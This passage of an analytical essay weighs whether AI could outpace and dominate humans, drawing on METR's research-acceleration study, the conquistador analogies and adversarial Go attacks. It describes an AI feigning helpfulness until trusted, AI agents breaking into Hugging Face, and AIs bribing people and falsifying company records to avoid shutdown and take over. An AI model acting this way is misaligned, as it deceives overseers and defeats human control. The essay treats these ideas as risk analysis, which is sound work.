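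Genewein and colleagues estimate that the resources for AI are already growing about tenfold a year. They round this down from about 11, the product of three annual increases: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of each unit. If that continued for a decade, resources would grow ten-billion-fold, enough to run more copies of each of today's AIs than there are people. AI researchers can affect the algorithms most directly, while companies still need time to raise money and build chip factories.

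Universalists could reply that criticism in AI research requires experiments, and that extra copies would have to wait for computing time. This may well be true, but it is an argument about bottlenecks, much closer to Chollet's objection than to Deutsch's.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In 2026 researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

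The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The result did surprise people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

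Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster researchers must be working for AI progress to double in speed. AI models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a speedup of between two and three times.

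Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doing research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra compares this to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved as much by hiring more people, however many.

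These figures bear on the claim that knowledge would grow for an AI much as it does for us. At one company, knowledge of how to build AI has apparently begun to grow about twice as fast because AI is helping to create it. The figures don't test the other half of the universalist objection, that no AI could exceed human range, so a defender of Deutsch can accept them all and still hold that view. The benchmarks consist of tasks that people set and know how to mark, and Cotra's time warp gives human researchers more days but not a new kind of thought.

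Such a defender might add that Claude is only a tool and that Anthropic's staff create the knowledge. But the objection is about what the first general AI could do. If AIs that aren't general in Deutsch's sense can accelerate research this much, an explosion might begin before anyone builds one that is.

This evidence partly supports Chollet. The self-improving system is a company of people, models and chips, roughly as he described, and a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled progress because experiments still need computing power. But even that doubling counts against his claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck, since speeding up the researchers should then have made little difference.

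A single doubling falls short of an explosion and is compatible with all three rows of the table. Cotra points out that if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

### The forecasts of late 2026

Earlier in 2026, Patel, who had interviewed Deutsch, would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

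Patel's main reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. He agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that there is little evidence that AIs can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. But they had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, without that ability. Patel thinks the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, while AI companies mostly want methods that work, which they can test by measuring the results. If he is right, Deutsch's view that science begins when someone sees a problem does little to rule out an explosion, because the companies already know which problem they want to solve.

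One objector, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the difficulty is in choosing what to measure, since an AI can learn to score well on a test without acquiring the ability being tested. Patel answered that good general measures exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argued that a better learning method tends to help with everything. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

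That answers part of Wu's objection. The video-game test would be hard to pass by a trick, at least if the games were really new. But someone still has to notice when a measure no longer tracks the ability it was meant to track, and a faster loop leaves people less time to notice.

Another reader, who used AI at work and saw nothing like the progress Patel described, doubted that Patel used it in a real job. Patel agreed that today's AIs are worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He expects AIs that are good only at AI research to produce as much general progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

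In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AIs with a fixed stock of chips and data could improve their own software enough to make ten years of progress in about six months. He puts the chance of this within the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 per cent.

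They disagree about how long the feedback would last before the easy gains ran out. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027, AIs will be able to beat any game on the video-game store Steam and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence by then.

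## Whether understanding a rival's plan is enough to avoid defeat

Suppose an intelligence explosion happens and no AI in it ever has a thought that humans couldn't understand. Conclusion A would be true, but Conclusion B, that AI could not dominate humans as humans dominate apes, would need a further argument, as chess shows. A grandmaster who has lost to a chess program can go through the game afterwards, try other moves and see how the program would have answered them. By the evening the grandmaster may understand exactly why the attack succeeded, but the next day the program wins again with a different attack.

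Understanding a rival's plan prevents defeat only if people notice that there is a plan, work it out before the rival completes it, and can stop it. Conclusion A guarantees only that they could work it out eventually.

### Plans that nobody sees in time

A plan can be easy to understand and still escape notice. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, describes one in 80,000 Hours' 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. An AI that wanted power might do best to make no move for it and be as helpful and honest as it could. People would put it in charge of more and more, until it wrote everyone's code and they had learned to trust it. While it waited for its chance, it would behave just like an AI that really is helpful. Researchers might find signs of deception inside the model, but Karnofsky doubts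 that these would convince anyone if the AI had never misbehaved.

People may also notice a plan too late to stop it. Suppose thieves need 30 days to empty a bank's accounts. The staff notice on day 22, take five days to work out the scheme and need ten more to block it, so they finish a week too late. Even if they had understood the scheme instantly, they would have been two days late. They would have saved the money if they had noticed it on day 12. A rival that thought thousands of times faster than people do could need far less than 30 days, at least for plans that don't have to wait for physical events.

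According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Only afterwards did outside investigators work out how the agents had done it.

Finally, a person can see a plan early, understand all of it and still have no way to stop it. This happens in chess when every legal move leads to checkmate, and it has also happened to whole peoples.

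### The Spanish conquests

The Aztecs, the Incas and the Spaniards who conquered them were all human, so they did not differ in the range of things they could understand. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue that a small force can sometimes take over a far larger society without an enormous advantage.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the imperial palace, but lost many of his men when the city rose against him. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. After defeating the Aztecs, the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies.

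Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, let him approach because Pizarro promised that he came in peace. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his attendants and took him prisoner. The Incas knew what deception was and could have understood a plan to kidnap their emperor, but they misjudged what these strangers would dare to do.

Manco Inca, whom the Spanish later installed as a puppet ruler, saw their aims and methods at close quarters. By the time he escaped and led a revolt, he understood them far better than Atahualpa had, but they already held the capital, Cuzco, and had local allies. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city. His followers' morale fell, and he eventually retreated.

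Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons alone explain these victories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that the Spaniards mostly fought with swords, that their guns took two minutes to reload, and that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He guesses that they also had more experience of this kind of venture. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. If so, part of the Spanish advantage was knowledge, which Deutsch thinks anyone can acquire, but people may acquire it too late to avoid defeat.

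One reader of the essay objected that disease, rather than technology or strategy, was the main cause. Smallpox spread through the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived. It killed the emperor and his successor, which led to a civil war between two surviving sons. Within a few years it had killed most of the population. The reader added that Africans already had immunity to these diseases, and that Europeans couldn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three history books.

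The caveat seems worth keeping. Even if only one in ten of several million people had survived, the survivors would have outnumbered Pizarro's soldiers by more than a thousand to one, but people who have lost their leaders and are fighting one another can't use that advantage. In Kokotajlo's third case, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without the help of a plague or a civil war. But he wanted to hold ports rather than rule empires, and he had better ships and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro.

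The disease objection gives little support to conclusion B. Smallpox helped the Spanish, but neither side understood what caused it, so this advantage didn't come from any deeper understanding.

Another objection is that it is misleading to say a few hundred men defeated millions. Kokotajlo notes that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. Commenters on the talk pointed out, with support from *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, that Mexico contained many mutually hostile peoples who sought allies against each other. After the conquest, the Spanish ruled through local elites and took over existing tribute systems, and they needed much longer to establish direct control.

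Kokotajlo's account of conquest also suggests a more worrying way to lose, in which an ally understands its own bargain completely and still helps to bring about foreign rule over everyone. It describes conquest as mostly diplomacy, with each victory bringing new allies for the next battle. The people of Tlaxcala, a city that joined Cortés, wanted to defeat the Aztecs and did, and they were treated better than other peoples afterwards. In Kokotajlo's AI version, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers are in charge.

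We can't tell from these cases how often such takeovers succeed. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and when someone asked about failures, he thought perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. But one success is enough to refute the idea that an equal range of understanding protects a people from conquest.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

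The conquistadors were few, but Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than people could win because there would be so many of them.

Karnofsky's argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. If training takes roughly 10^30 operations and running one copy takes roughly 10^14 a second, each copy uses about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year. The computers that trained the AI could then run some 300 million copies for a year. His estimate, based on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, was several hundred million. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each, so their number might reach billions.

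Karnofsky argues that the obvious defence, switching off the servers, might fail because AIs could persuade, pay or threaten people into renting property and servers for them. They could also exploit security flaws to falsify a company's records, so that they appeared to be working on its business while they did something else. Once they had a safe base, they could build up enough destructive power to make governments hesitate to attack it, as governments now hesitate to attack some small countries.

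He expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which rebels mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, then act together quickly when they see a real chance. People who had seen only scattered incidents might have little time to react.

This argument doesn't require an AI to have ideas that humans can't understand, or even to be cleverer than a skilled professional. It does require the AIs to want to overthrow humanity and to cooperate with each other, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. The estimate of how many AIs there would be comes from a forecast.

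Deutsch's defenders can reasonably question the assumption that the AIs would cooperate. Deutsch believes any true AGI would be a person who forms its own ideas, and 300 million such people should disagree about nearly everything, as humans do. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky himself suggests that AIs at different companies might find it hard to coordinate. But copies of one AI would at least begin with the same aims, which no human army has ever done. Cortés also won even though he had to fight a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Karnofsky thinks people would be in serious trouble if nearly all AIs were trying to take over, even if the AIs had different reasons.

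### What human defenders have on their side

Universalists can point out that people can judge a rival's plans without being as good at planning. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 may take 23 divisions, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. For very large numbers, the difference is enormous. If AIs had to justify their plans before anyone acted on them, people might stay in control of machines that plan far better than people do.

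This works best when people know exactly what they are checking for, as with a multiplication, which is either right or wrong. An engineer who reviews an AI's design for a power grid can check that it will deliver electricity, but also has to ask whether it could do anything else, and nobody has a complete list of things to look for. Refusing any design that people didn't fully understand would be safer but slower, and a competitor who skipped the review would get the better grid first. An AI that meant harm might also not submit its real plan.

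Defenders may have AIs too. Karnofsky argues that the side with 90 per cent of the resources usually wins, and that several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. These guard AIs could watch at machine speed, which would help a great deal against plans that move too fast for people. But somebody has to know that the guards are loyal, and an AI waiting for its chance to turn on people would seem loyal too. If the guards are loyal, conclusion B may well be true, but people's safety would then depend more on the goals of those AIs than on human powers of explanation.

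Deutsch hopes more broadly that open societies defeat their enemies because they let people criticise, and so find and correct mistakes faster. Japan's nineteenth-century history partly fits this hope. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan was far behind in military technology. Its leaders saw the threat, studied foreign industry and weapons, and within about fifty years had an army and navy that could defeat Russia. They did this without any new mental capacity, but they needed those fifty years, and their rivals were improving far more slowly than people fear AI will.

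Openness has also failed to save some societies Deutsch admires. He treats ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence as places where a culture of criticism began to flourish and then ended. Sparta defeated Athens in war, though few people would say Sparta was better at correcting its errors. A society that learns faster should win a long enough contest, but it can lose before then. And if AIs criticised one another's ideas faster than people do, Deutsch's argument would favour the AIs.

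### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go provides the best evidence that people can defeat a much stronger machine. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The best programs are far stronger than any human in normal play. One of them, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

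*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned to lure it into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. It then surrounded the ring from outside and captured all of it. The attacker won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of play. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before every move, which takes over an hour on a very good home computer. Yet the attacker otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs.

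KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. The superhuman player failed to detect in time a plan that a human beginner can understand.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Pelrine then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked version of KataGo on a public server, without a computer's help during play. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

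Deutsch's defenders could use this result more than they have. The attacking program won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained against. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other people used the trick to beat ELF OpenGo and several other programs. They seem to have understood why the ring was vulnerable, so they could adapt the idea to a new opponent, which is what Deutsch means by the reach of an explanation.

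But people had played against KataGo for years without finding the trick. Another AI found it, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo and unlimited practice games. KataGo also couldn't learn from one game to the next. A hostile AI might not let anyone practise against a copy of it, and it might change its strategy after the first defeat.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by training the program on positions that contained the ring. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this repair and two of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to improve for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old type had caused the blind spot. They trained a new attacker against each repaired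 program. The table gives the results when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Games the new attacker won (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42 |
| A transformer network | 78 |

All these attackers used variations on the ring. The variations look similar to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against, but the repaired programs didn't recognise the new ones. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture. A human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

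The repairs made attacks take more effort, and it took little effort to protect a program against any one attack that stayed the same. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to correct blind spots was continuing through 2025, and in August 2026 the KataGo project began to use transformers in its main training run. Changing the network may not be enough by itself, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness.

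This gives some hope to people who have to stop a dangerous AI, because even a very strong system may have a flaw they can learn to exploit. But the experiments favoured the attacker, and people have weaknesses too. An AI that could practise on accurate models of people might find a trick that works on nearly all of us, and teaching billions of people to resist each new version of the trick would take much longer than retraining a Go program.

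### How much of the ape comparison survives

Chimpanzees can neither understand what humans do to their forests nor stop it. If conclusion A is true, humans, unlike chimpanzees, could understand what a rival was doing. But who controls the future depends only on whether humans could stop it. Chimpanzees who understood everything about logging would still lose their trees if they couldn't keep the loggers out.

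People and other organisms can also resist a threat without understanding it, although understanding usually helps. Edward Jenner introduced a vaccine against smallpox in 1796, about a century before anyone identified a virus. Bacteria understand nothing, yet they survive many antibiotics by evolving resistance.

Aaronson's example of AIs as sped-up Einsteins shows how humans could understand a rival without being safe from it. Humans could still follow the AIs' results. They could also eat, drink and enjoy their lives, but Aaronson adds in passing that this is true only if the AIs can't or don't want to prevent it.

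Humans have advantages that apes never had, and some of them come from understanding. People can bargain with an AI, ask it for reasons and form alliances with other AIs against it. They can recognise a dangerous AI before anyone builds it, whereas apes had no chance to decide whether humans should exist. People also start out controlling the power stations, chip factories and armies. But they could hand these over one at a time because an AI ran each of them better, even while understanding what they were doing at every step.
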